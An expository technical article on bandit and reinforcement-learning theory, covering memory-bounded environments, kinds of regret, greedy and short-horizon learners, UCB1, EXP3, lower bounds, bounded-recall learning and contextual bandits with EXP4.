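# Environments in which reward depends only on recent history, and what short-horizon learners can guarantee in them

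## What it means for reward to depend on recent history

In a sequential decision problem, a learner picks an action at each step and the environment returns a reward. These problems differ in how much of the past affects the current reward. In the simplest ones, the reward depends only on the current action. In others, it also depends on the last few actions, or on the whole past, with older events weighted less. How well a learner can do while neglecting the long run depends heavily on how long past events continue to affect the reward.

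The theorems come from two fields that overlap considerably. Online learning deals with rewards that may change from step to step in the worst possible way, while reinforcement learning mostly deals with environments that have states and transition probabilities. Researchers in the two fields count memory and measure success differently, so a bound copied from one field into the other can easily be wrong.

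### The loop, the history and memory length

At step t the learner chooses an action aₜ from a set of K actions, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards up to the present step. A *policy* is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing the next action based on the history. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) lets the probability of each observation and reward depend on the complete history. This setting is about as general as possible, and every class of environments below restricts it.

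Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. Many papers instead use losses, which the learner tries to keep small, and these convert to rewards by reward = 1 − loss. The conversion preserves the size of the difference between two totals, so regret bounds carry over unchanged. In most of these settings the learner gets *bandit feedback*, meaning that it sees only the reward of the action it took.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the reward at step t as a function of every action so far, rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), and suppose that an adversary fixes the whole list of functions before the first step. This may sound like a weak adversary, but it gives up nothing, because a function that takes the learner's past actions as input can encode any reaction to them. The environment has *memory length m* if, at every step t and for all choices of actions,

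rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) = rₜ(a′₁, …, a′ₜ₋ₘ₋₁, aₜ₋ₘ, …, aₜ).

Changing any action more than m steps back does not affect the current reward. With m = 0, the reward depends only on the current action, and the adversary is *oblivious*, meaning that its reward functions may change over time but never in response to the learner. A penalty for switching actions is an example with m = 1, since it depends only on whether aₜ differs from aₜ₋₁.

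A second example, called the waiting example, has two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1/2. Action B gives a reward of 1 if the previous m actions were all B, and 0 otherwise, including during the first m steps. The memory length is exactly m, and a learner must choose B for m consecutive steps with no reward before it can get the higher reward.

Papers differ on whether m counts the current action. Here m always means the number of *past* actions, so m = 0 is memoryless. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) matches this definition, with a loss that depends on the strategies from step t − m to step t. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, include the current action, so their memoryless case is m = 1. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also includes the present,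 since the opponent responds to the last m policies, counting the current one. Malik and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to their m, which is m + 1 in the notation used here. Substituting m = 0 without this conversion would imply zero regret in an ordinary bandit, which no learner can guarantee.

### Why a short window of observations is a weaker restriction

Suppose the memory length is 3 and the learner makes a mistake at step 10. The mistake can lower the rewards of steps 10 to 13. From step 14 on, the learner collects the same rewards it would have collected if it had chosen better at step 10 and acted the same way afterward. When reward depends only on a window of the learner's own recent actions, every mistake stops affecting reward in this way after a known number of steps.

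Reinforcement learning usually restricts the environment differently, by assuming that it is *k-th order Markov*, meaning that the next observation and reward depend only on the last k steps of observations and actions. With k = 1, it is a Markov decision process (MDP). This restriction is much weaker, because observations can carry forward the influence of events from more than k steps ago.

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, illustrates the problem with an environment called Heaven and Hell. In the first step the learner opens one of two unmarked doors. One leads to heaven, where rewards are plentiful, and the other to hell, where there are none, and the learner can never leave either. In the simplest version, heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step and hell gives 0. Each observation after the first step repeats the one before it, whatever the learner does. The last observation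 is therefore enough to predict the next observation and reward, so the environment is first-order Markov (k = 1). But the definition of memory length requires writing the reward as a function of actions alone, and even the reward at step 1,000,000 depends on the action at step 1, so no finite m satisfies the definition.

An *absorbing state* is one that the learner can never leave. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gives an example with two environments. In one, every reward is 1 if the learner's first action was 1 and 0 if it was 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Whichever action the learner tries first, it will receive zero reward forever in one of the two environments, while a learner that knew which environment it was in would receive full reward in both. Remembering past observations does not help, because the learner discovers its mistake from the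 first reward but no later action can correct it.

A short observation window therefore doesn't limit how long an action matters. That takes a further condition, such as recoverability, which requires that the best long-run average reward stay within reach after any finite run of actions. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) studies this condition.

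The reverse inclusion holds if the reward function stays fixed over time. The last m actions are part of the recent history, so a fixed reward function of those actions and the current one is Markov of order m + 1. (Legg counts the current action, so order n covers it and n − 1 past actions.) The waiting example is therefore an (m + 1)-th order Markov environment. It also has a very helpful property, which is that the learner's actions have no consequences beyond m steps.

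### What makes a learner short-horizon

The limits so far all apply to the environment, whereas "short-horizon" describes the learner. Authors use this term and similar phrases for at least three largely unrelated properties.

A *greedy* learner picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward. In the waiting example, a greedy learner that has the correct reward for every action in every situation still plays A forever. It starts with A because B gives a reward of 0 at the first step, and each time it plays A, B will give 0 at the next step too, so it never begins the run of B's.

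An algorithm's name may not show that it is greedy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, notes that classes of environments and classes of algorithms often share names, which it calls confusing. A "contextual bandit algorithm" learns which action gives the most immediate reward in the current situation. It can also be run in an environment that is not a contextual bandit, where it is a greedy learner, whatever its designer intended.

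Other learners do look ahead, but only over a short *planning horizon*. A planner may count the rewards of the next h steps and ignore the rest, or it may multiply a reward i steps ahead by γⁱ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With discounting, the planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Legg gives an example similar to the waiting example. One agent receives 0.5 at every step, and another receives 0.1 for the first 90 steps and 1 from then on. Their discounted totals are equal when γ⁹⁰ = 4/9, so the second agent's total is larger only when γ exceeds about 0.991, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about 111 steps. Even at γ = 0.98, the first agent has the larger total.

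The remaining property is that a learner may *remember only recent data*, for instance by estimating each action's reward from the last w times it tried that action. The random error of such an estimate is of order 1/√w however long the learner runs, so the learner will keep confusing two actions whose average rewards differ by less than that. This limit comes from discarding old rewards, which is different from having little storage. A running average of all past rewards takes little storage, yet it depends on every reward since the start. *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (2026) measures a learner's memory in bits and finds that sublinear regret (defined below) is possible with a number of bits that grows only polylogarithmically in the number of actions and steps.

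This last property is in some tension with learning. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that learning agents are not Markov. An agent that knows an MDP can choose optimally from the last observation alone, but an agent that is still learning how the MDP works must use more of the history.

The three properties can occur in any combination. A textbook bandit algorithm optimizes only for immediate reward but keeps statistics from the whole run. A planner may look hundreds of steps ahead using a model fitted to the last hour of data. A theorem about one of these learners rarely applies to the others, so a claim that "myopic" learners do well in some environment is hard to assess unless its author specifies which kind.

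### External, policy and complete policy regret

Regret is the reward that a learner missed relative to some benchmark over T steps. Everything turns on the benchmark. In the formulas below, a₁, …, a_T are the learner's actual actions and the sums run over all T steps:

- external regret = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)
- policy regret = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)
- complete policy regret = max over all sequences b₁, …, b_T of Σ rₜ(b₁, …, bₜ) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

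If the learner randomises, authors usually take the expected value of its rewards. External regret compares the learner's rewards with what it would have earned if a different action were substituted at each step, leaving its real past unchanged. Policy regret compares them with what the best fixed action would have earned had the learner played it from the start, including the effect on how the environment responds. Complete policy regret allows any sequence of actions in that comparison, so it is never smaller than policy regret. Malik and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also uses this standard, where the aim is to collect as much reward as possible.

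Against an oblivious adversary, the learner's actual past actions don't affect the reward, so external regret and policy regret are equal. If the adversary has any memory, the two can differ, and the waiting example shows by how much.

Suppose the learner plays A at every step, with m at least 1, and so earns T/2. External regret evaluates B at each step against the learner's actual past, which is all A's. B earns 0 every time because the previous actions were not B. By this measure the fixed action B scores 0 and the fixed action A scores T/2, so the learner's external regret is 0. Policy regret instead compares the learner with one that played B from the start, which would have earned 0 for the first m steps and 1 for each of the remaining T − m. The policy regret is therefore (T − m) − T/2 = T/2 − m, as long as T is at least 2m. With m = 10 and T = 1,000, the learner earns 500 where 990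 was available, yet its external regret is still 0. Complete policy regret is also T/2 − m, since no sequence beats playing B throughout. The first m steps of every run of B's earn nothing, so it is best to have only one run and to start it immediately.

A learner who plays B throughout also has zero external regret once T reaches 2m. External regret therefore doesn't distinguish the two learners, though over a long run one receives nearly twice as much reward as the other. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, which describes an impossible situation where the environment reacts to the actions the learner actually took while the learner plays something else. An algorithm can exploit this benchmark. Suppose that after a certain action the environment gives a reward of 0 for every action at the next step. An algorithm that always repeats this action keeps its external regret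 below a constant, the best possible growth rate, because every alternative also gets a reward of 0 after the first step.

*Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026), a paper on linear bandits whose state is the last M actions, uses this kind of construction in its lower-bound argument. In its environments, the mean reward stays at zero until the learner has played one particular action M times in a row. Until then, the learner's data look the same as in an environment where the mean reward is always zero.

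External regret can reveal a failure that policy regret misses, the reverse of the waiting example, so neither measure is always stricter. Malik and colleagues give an example with two actions, which has m = 1 in the counting used here. Each action pays 1 if the learner did not play it at the previous step and 0 if it did. A learner that always repeats one action earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Its policy regret is 0, because always repeating the other action would have earned the same total. Its complete policy regret is T − 1, because alternating between the actions pays 1 at every step. Malik and colleagues say that the external regret is also zero, but this appears to be a mistake. Their formula keeps the learner's past and swaps in the other action, which then pays 1 at every step, so the external regret is T − 1.

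For environments that react to the learner, policy regret has nonetheless become the usual measure in online learning; *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* calls external regret inadequate there. The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step tends to zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary with unlimited memory, so some bound on memory is necessary. In the waiting example, the regret T/2 − m is linear in T, and the learner who plays A keeps losing about half a unit per step.

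Most theorems state regret up to constants and logarithms. O(√T) means "at most some constant times √T", and Õ(√T), read "O-tilde", also hides factors that are logarithmic in T or in the other quantities. Ω and Ω̃ do the same for lower bounds. This notation is useful for comparing growth rates, but it predicts poorly what happens in a run of a given length. For example, the bound of Malik and colleagues is Õ(mK√T) in short form, but the full statement includes a constant factor of 1,200. With two actions and their m = 2, and with the logarithms left out, that bound exceeds T, and is therefore vacuous, until T passes about 23 million.

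### How the classes fit together

The taxonomy in the third chapter of Legg's thesis is the closest thing to an overview of these classes. It defines each class by the part of the history that the next observation and reward may depend on. Bandits are among the narrowest classes. MDPs contain bandits (Leike's thesis describes a bandit as an MDP with a single state), and higher-order Markov environments contain MDPs. All of these are contained in partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the learner sees only a noisy or incomplete signal of the underlying state. These inclusions don't account for a technicality in Legg's definition of MDPs, which ignores the learner's first action.

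Some of the larger classes also reduce to smaller ones when the environment is described differently. Legg proves that any n-th order MDP becomes a first-order one if the record of the last n steps is treated as the observation, because the next record depends only on the current record and action. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) has a related lemma, that a finite, ergodic MDP can model any stationary, ergodic n-Markov environment (roughly, one whose rules stay fixed and where the learner can always get back to any state). However, these records can require many states. With K actions there are Kᵐ possible records of the last m actions, and Arora and colleagues cite this exponential growth as a reason not to treat memory-bounded adversaries as ordinary reinforcement learning. Sometimes a shorter summary is enough. In the waiting example, the state can be the number of B's the learner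 has just played in a row, up to m, which gives m + 1 states instead of 2ᵐ.

Legg's taxonomy has no adversarial class and no contextual bandits. Its closest equivalent to a contextual bandit is the classification problem, where each new case is independent of everything before it and the reward depends on whether the learner labels it correctly. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* does include contextual bandits, treating them as MDPs whose episodes last a single step. Legg calls classification problems "passive" because the learner's actions affect reward but cannot affect later observations. Ryabko and Hutter use the word only for environments where actions affect neither.

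In the table, "fixed" means that the rule for generating rewards does not change over time. The rows on adversaries and fading dependence go beyond Legg's classes.

| Class | What the present reward may depend on | Inclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed | Current action | The smallest class here; m = 0 |
| Oblivious adversary | Current action and the step number | Contains bandits; m = 0 |
| Contextual bandit, fixed | Current action and the observed situation | Contains bandits; an MDP if situations arrive independently |
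| Function of the last m actions, fixed | Current action and the m before it | Contains bandits; Markov of order m + 1 |
| Adversary with memory length m | Current action, the m before it and the step number | Contains the fixed functions of the last m actions and, with m = 0, the oblivious adversary |
| MDP | Last observation and current action | Contains bandits and independent contextual bandits; m may be infinite |
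| k-th order Markov | Last k steps of observations and actions | Contains MDPs and reduces to them |
| POMDP | A hidden state, and so possibly the whole history | Contains all k-th order Markov environments |
| Fading dependence | The whole past, with a weight that shrinks with age | Contains memory length m, as the case where the weight is zero beyond m steps |

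## Bandits, where reward depends only on the current action

A K-armed bandit is a decision problem with K actions, called *arms*, and memory length m = 0. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys its two main versions. In the *stochastic* bandit, arm i has a fixed reward distribution with mean μᵢ, unknown to the learner, and each play of the arm draws independently from that distribution. In the *adversarial* bandit, an adversary may give each arm any reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The adversary here is oblivious, so its rewards form a fixed table. Both versions use bandit feedback.

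### Why a greedy learner fails without planning being at fault

When m = 0, the total reward is r₁(a₁) + … + r_T(a_T). Each action appears in only one term, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. A planning horizon of one step therefore loses no reward, unlike in the waiting example, where the learner must give up reward now to get more later. In the stochastic bandit, the same arm is best at every step, and Malik and colleagues note that a learner with zero external regret there also has zero complete policy regret.

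This equivalence holds for expected rewards, which are also the usual basis for regret in stochastic bandits. Each play of arm i adds the *gap* Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ to the regret, where μ* is the highest mean. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer to compare against the arm with the highest mean rather than the arm with the highest total reward in a particular run, because luck alone can change an arm's total by an amount of order √T.

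The learner still has to estimate the arms' mean rewards. Its actions determine what data it has for those estimates, even though they cannot change later rewards. A greedy learner that ranks the arms by their average reward so far does not account for this effect.

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise 0. The learner tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1 on these first tries. The worse arm's average then stays above 0, so the learner never returns to the better arm, whose average remains 0, and loses 0.1 per step on average. This case alone makes the expected regret over T steps at least about 0.2 × 0.1 × T = 0.02T, or 20,000 over a million steps. The total is somewhat higher because a tie followed by bad luck can have the same result.

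*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has a similar example, in which the greedy learner gets stuck with probability 1/4. It also notes that the learner would not fail this way if it saw the reward of every arm at each step. With that feedback, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean) shows that the greedy learner's total expected regret on the two arms above stays below about 20, however large T is.

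More initial data helps less than one might expect. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that a learner that first tries each arm N₀ times abandons the better arm with probability at least proportional to the gap Δ. This is a much stronger bound than the chance that the better arm pays 0 on every initial try, which is about one in 100 million for N₀ = 20. The exercise's bound can hold only while N₀ is at most of order 1/Δ², or 100 tries for a gap of 0.1, because with much more data the averages would almost always rank the arms correctly. The textbook also gives a failure result for a Bayesian learner that always plays the arm with the highest posterior mean. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes from work along these lines that a positive probability of failure is typical for K-armed bandits.

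Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, characterize exactly when the greedy learner succeeds, assuming it knows that the true means belong to some finite set of possibilities. They define a *decoy* as a possible set of means whose best arm is suboptimal in reality but has the same mean in both cases. If the two arms are unrelated, the means (0.4, 0.5) are a decoy for (0.6, 0.5). A learner that believes the decoy plays the second arm and sees an average near 0.5, as it expects. If a decoy exists, the greedy learner gets stuck on it with positive, though possibly very small, probability. If none exists, its regret grows only logarithmically. For example, a learner that knows the two means add up to 1.1 can infer from the second arm alone that the first is better. Slivkins and colleagues stress that any reasonable algorithm solves such problems easily, so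 solving them is weak evidence that the greedy learner is a good one.

A greedy learner can also do well when there are very many arms. If many of them are nearly optimal, the learner can drop several after unlucky rewards and still settle on a good one. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls this "free" exploration.

### Upper confidence bounds

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus is larger for arms the learner has tried less. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed the best-known version, UCB1. It plays each arm once and then, at each step t, plays the arm with the highest index

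(average reward of arm i) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times it has played arm i so far. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, traces this formula to work by Agrawal in 1995.

In the unlucky start above, the better arm pays 0 and the worse arm pays 1. At step 3 their indices are about 1.48 and 2.48, so UCB1 plays the worse arm. Each further play shrinks that arm's bonus, while the better arm's bonus keeps growing with ln t, so no finite run of bad luck can exclude an arm permanently. Even if the worse arm pays 1 every time, the better arm has the higher index by step 7, and the learner tries it again.

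The bonus also limits the regret from exploration. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that UCB1 can play a worse arm with gap Δ at a given step only if the best arm's index has fallen below its true mean, the worse arm's average exceeds its own mean by more than the bonus, or the learner has tried the worse arm fewer than 8 ln T/Δ² times. The first two are estimation errors, and their expected number stays bounded as T grows. The third condition limits the remaining plays, because after that many tries the bonus is too small to make up for the gap. Each play of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the regret is at most (8/Δ) ln T + 2 for each worse arm.

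For the two example arms, this bound is 80 ln T + 2, or about 1,107 over a million steps. It is uninformative for about the first 7,000 steps, when even a learner that always played the worse arm would have less regret than the bound allows. The bound also applies to regret averaged over runs. Most runs have regret near that average, but the probability of regret of order T falls only polynomially in T.

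An *ε-greedy* learner plays a random arm with probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. If ε is fixed, regret grows linearly because the learner never stops exploring. Reducing ε in proportion to 1/t can make regret logarithmic, but the right constant of proportionality depends on the smallest gap, which is usually unknown. *Thompson sampling* draws a possible mean for each arm from its posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. Its regret is essentially the same as UCB's.

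### EXP3 and rewards without a fixed distribution

UCB relies on past averages predicting future rewards, which an adversary can prevent. UCB is also deterministic apart from ties, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can work out all its choices in advance. With two arms, the adversary can give reward 0 to the arm that UCB, or any other deterministic learner, is about to play and reward 1 to the other. Over T rounds, the learner gets no reward, while one of the arms has a total reward of at least T/2.

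EXP3 avoids this by randomizing. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced it without any statistical assumptions about the rewards. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyze, with loss = 1 − reward, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw an arm from the current probabilities p₁, …, p_K, which all start at 1/K.
2. Estimate the loss of the chosen arm as its observed loss divided by the probability of choosing it. Estimate the loss of every other arm as 0.
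3. Add these estimates to each arm's running total L̂ᵢ, and make the new probabilities proportional to exp(−ηL̂ᵢ), where η is a small learning rate.

Dividing the observed loss by the probability of playing that arm makes the estimates correct on average. If the learner plays an arm with probability 1/10 and the arm's loss is 1, the estimate is 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The learner therefore has an unbiased estimate of every arm's loss, even though it observes the loss of only the arm it plays.

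The greedy learner's lock-in cannot happen here, because no probability ever reaches 0. A single result also has little effect. With two arms and η set for a million steps, a loss on the first play lowers that arm's probability from 0.5 to about 0.4996. An arm's estimated total loss grows only when the learner plays it, so each loss on a favored arm makes the others look better.

The expected external regret of EXP3 is at most KTη/2 + (ln K)/η. The first term comes from the noise in the estimates and the second from how slowly the learner moves away from equal probabilities. The best choice of η gives a bound of √(2TK ln K), or about 1,665 for two arms and a million steps. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can reduce η over time, which gives a bound of 2√(TK ln K). These bounds hold for every table of rewards, but noisy estimates can make a single run much worse than the average. The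 variant EXP3.P corrects this by adding a small bias to the estimates and some uniform exploration.

EXP3 has a wider guarantee than UCB1, but it can perform worse when the arms are stochastic. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) reports simulations over 10,000 and 10 million steps using arms with means of 0.5 and 0.6, as in the example above. EXP3 matched or beat UCB1 in the short run and did worse in the long run.

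### Two lower bounds that seem to disagree

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that logarithmic regret is the best possible for a stochastic bandit. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the result for arms that pay 0 or 1, it applies to any learner that plays worse arms less often than every power of T, whatever the means are. This condition excludes learners such as one that always plays the first arm, which has zero regret if that arm happens to be best. For all other sets of means, the regret divided by ln T is eventually at least

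Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*), with kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. The quantity kl(p, q) measures how quickly draws from an arm with mean p provide evidence that its mean is not q. The proof imagines raising the worse arm's mean to just above that of the best arm. A good learner would have to play this arm most of the time in the altered problem, so in the real one it must try the arm often enough to tell the two problems apart.

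For the example arms, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, so the regret grows at least as fast as (0.1/0.0204) ln T, or about 4.9 ln T. At a million steps this is 68, or about 680 plays of the worse arm. UCB1's guarantee is about 16 times as large. A refinement called KL-UCB avoids most of that difference. For any factor above 1, its regret is at most that factor times the Lai-Robbins rate, plus a constant.

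The *minimax* bound looks much more pessimistic. For every learner and every T, there is some set of stochastic arms on which the regret is at least √(KT)/20. For two arms and a million steps, √(KT) is about 1,400, but with the constant that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove, the bound is only about 71. The bound holds because the learner plays at least one arm no more than T/K times, which is too few to distinguish a mean of 1/2 from a mean of 1/2 + √(K/T). Missing an advantage of that size for T steps adds up to a regret of about √(KT).

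The bounds are compatible because the arms and T are chosen in a different order. Lai and Robbins fix the arms and let T grow, so any gap eventually becomes easy to detect. In the minimax bound, T is fixed first, and the arms are then chosen with a gap so small that T steps are barely enough to detect it. With two arms and a million steps, this gap is about 0.0014. The Lai-Robbins formula would then give a regret of nearly 4,900, but always playing the worse arm gives a regret of only 1,400. The formula describes the limit as T grows, and a million steps is too few to approach that limit with these arms. One algorithm, MOSS, achieves both rates up to constants when all the gaps are equal, as they always are with two arms.

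The table collects the figures for the two example arms.

| Learner or limit | Regret after T steps | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, after one try of each arm | At least about 0.02T | 20,000 |
| EXP3, upper bound | √(4T ln 2) | 1,665 |
| UCB1, upper bound | 80 ln T + 2 | 1,107 |
| Lai-Robbins lower bound | About 4.9 ln T, for large T | 68 |
| Minimax lower bound, for the worst pair of arms instead | √(2T)/20 | 71 |

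The minimax lower bound holds even for stochastic arms, and EXP3 comes within a logarithmic factor of its order against any oblivious adversary. Letting the rewards vary arbitrarily over time therefore adds little to worst-case external regret.

### What no learner can do when rewards vary

When rewards vary, even the best fixed arm may earn much less than the best sequence of arms, as a counterexample from Malik and colleagues shows. Before each step, an adversary flips a fair coin to decide which of two arms pays 1 and which pays 0. Every learner earns 1/2 per step on average, even if it sees both rewards afterward. The sequence that always picks the paying arm earns T over T steps, so the expected complete policy regret is T/2, or 500,000 over a million steps. Over those million steps, the best fixed arm earns about 400 more than T/2 on average, purely by chance, so the expected external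 regret is only about 400.

The reward here depends only on the current action, so always choosing the higher immediate reward would be optimal if the learner knew the next coin flip. Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to the independence of the reward functions at different steps, which makes the past useless for predicting the next function. Sublinear complete policy regret therefore requires some restriction on how rewards change over time, in addition to a short memory.

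### Learners with limited recall or storage

The guarantees for UCB and EXP3 assume that the learner's statistics cover its whole past. Schneider and Vodrahalli (2022), in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, study learners that can use only the rewards of the last M steps. Their setting is easier than a bandit in one respect, because the learner sees every action's reward after each step. Hedge, the standard algorithm in that setting, plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of η times that action's total past reward, and EXP3 does the same with estimated totals.

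Hedge with its recall limited to a sliding window of the last M steps fails on the following sequence of 3M steps (lower-order terms omitted).

| Steps | Rewards of actions 1 and 2 | Action ahead in the window | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to M | 1 and 0 | 1 | M |
| M to 3M/2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3M/2 to 5M/3 | 0 and 1 | 2 | M/6 |
| 5M/3 to 2M | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2M to 3M | 0 and 0 | 2, then 1 | 0 |

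The learner earns 7M/6, while action 1 yields 4M/3. In the fourth row, action 1 gives rewards again, but its lead in the window does not recover because each new reward replaces an old one that drops out at the same moment. The final M steps empty the window, so the adversary can repeat the sequence indefinitely. The learner therefore earns M/6 less than action 1 yields every 3M steps, or 1/18 less per step, and a longer window doesn't reduce this gap. Schneider and Vodrahalli prove this for every algorithm that puts nearly all its probability on an action that is clearly ahead in the window, which includes most standard algorithms.

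The learner does better if it restarts Hedge every M steps. Its regret in each block is then of order √(M log d), where d is the number of actions, or √((log d)/M) per step. No learner with this recall can improve on that order. Total regret is still linear in T when M is fixed, but regret per step now shrinks as M grows. With two actions, the guarantee falls below 1/18 once M exceeds about 225. The same block argument applies to bandit feedback, where EXP3 with K actions, restarted every M steps, has regret of at most √(2K(ln K)/M) per step.

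A learner that restarts on a schedule performs badly just after each restart, even when the rewards are steady. Schneider and Vodrahalli therefore also construct a learner that follows the same rule at every step and achieves the same order of regret. It picks a random starting point within the last M steps and plays as Hedge would if it had begun there. This gives more weight to recent rewards. Some such asymmetry is unavoidable, because any fixed rule that ignores the order of the last M rewards has constant regret per step.

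A limit on storage is less damaging. *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* gives an algorithm that uses polylogarithmic storage and has regret Õ(T^(2/3)K^(1/3)). The algorithm divides the run into blocks and keeps a small pool of arms in each. Within a block, it tries each arm in the pool once at a random step and otherwise plays according to fixed probabilities. It then passes the observed losses to a full-information learner with limited storage, which chooses the next pool.

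The previous best algorithm needed about √K bits and had regret of order T^(3/4)K^(1/4). With 1,000 arms and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret falls from about 178,000 to 100,000, compared with about 32,000 at the minimax rate of √(KT). Naming an arm that will do well over a future period is harder than keeping regret low, and requires memory proportional to K. Whether a bandit learner with polylogarithmic storage can reach √(KT) is still open.

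## Contextual bandits, where reward also depends on an observed situation

In a contextual bandit, the learner observes a *context* xₜ, a description of the current situation, at each step t before picking one of K actions. It then receives a reward whose mean r(xₜ, aₜ) depends on both the context and the chosen action aₜ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of online advertising, where the relevance of an ad depends on the page that displays it.

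The key assumption in a contextual bandit is that the learner's action does not affect the next context. Such contexts are called *exogenous*. In the causal diagrams in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, the only difference between an MDP and a contextual bandit is that the MDP has an arrow from the action to the next state. A doctor who treats a series of different patients faces a contextual bandit because, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out, treating one patient does not change the state of the next. Treating the same patient repeatedly is a different problem because each treatment can change that patient's next state.

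Papers differ in what else they assume about contexts. The strictest assumption is that each context is drawn independently from a fixed distribution μ. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) also allows each context to depend on the previous one. Greedy choice is optimal under either assumption, but some of the regret bounds below require the stricter one.

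### Why the greedy policy is optimal over any horizon

Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from context s with n steps left, and V′ the same quantity with n − 1 steps left. If contexts are independent draws from μ, then

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ μ(s′)V′(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all contexts s′. The sum is the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the highest r(s, a), however many steps remain. If the next context depends on the current one, the sum changes with s but still not with a, and the conclusion holds.

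A learner therefore loses nothing by planning only one step ahead. It still has to explore, since a greedy learner can get stuck on the wrong action in each context, as in an ordinary bandit. When contexts are exogenous, external regret and policy regret are also equal if both are defined over policies instead of fixed actions, because any other policy would have faced the same contexts.

When there are only S possible contexts, the learner can run a separate bandit algorithm in each one. A context that occurs Tₛ times adds regret of order √(KTₛ), and the total is at most of order √(SKT). No learner can improve on this order. Reinforcement learning papers write the rate as √(SAT), using A instead of K for the number of actions. With 100 contexts, two actions and a million steps, √(SKT) is about 14,000, ten times the rate for a single bandit.

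This approach fails when contexts have many features. Twenty yes-or-no features produce about a million contexts, so in a million steps the learner sees a typical context about once, and the bound exceeds T. To do better, the learner needs some link between contexts, either a limited set of policies or a model of the rewards.

### EXP4 and a set of N policies

Suppose the learner has N candidate policies, which this literature calls *experts*, and wants to do almost as well as the best of them. Auer and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this, EXP4, in the same paper as EXP3. It keeps a weight for each expert, and the weights sum to 1. Each step goes as follows:

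1. Every expert looks at the context and recommends a probability for each action.
2. The learner averages these recommendations using the current weights and draws an action from the result.
3. It estimates the loss of every action as EXP3 does.
4. It gives each expert the average of these estimates under that expert's own recommendation, adds this to the expert's running total, and lowers the weights of experts with high totals exponentially.

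The context matters only through the experts' recommendations. It does not appear in the learner's own calculations, as *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) notes. The rewards do not need a fixed distribution either.

One could instead treat the experts as arms and run EXP3 on them, which gives regret of order √(TN ln N). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that EXP4 reduces this to √(TK ln N). The improvement comes from step 4, where one observed reward updates the estimate for every expert that might have recommended that action. With 1,000 experts, two actions and a million steps, EXP3 has regret of about 83,000 and EXP4 about 3,700, ignoring constants.

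Because the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, the set of policies can be very large. There are K^S ways to assign one of K actions to each of S contexts, and taking all of them as experts gives a bound of √(SKT ln K), close to the rate for running a separate bandit in each context. But regret is measured only against the best expert in the set, so a learner can have low regret and still earn little reward if every expert is poor.

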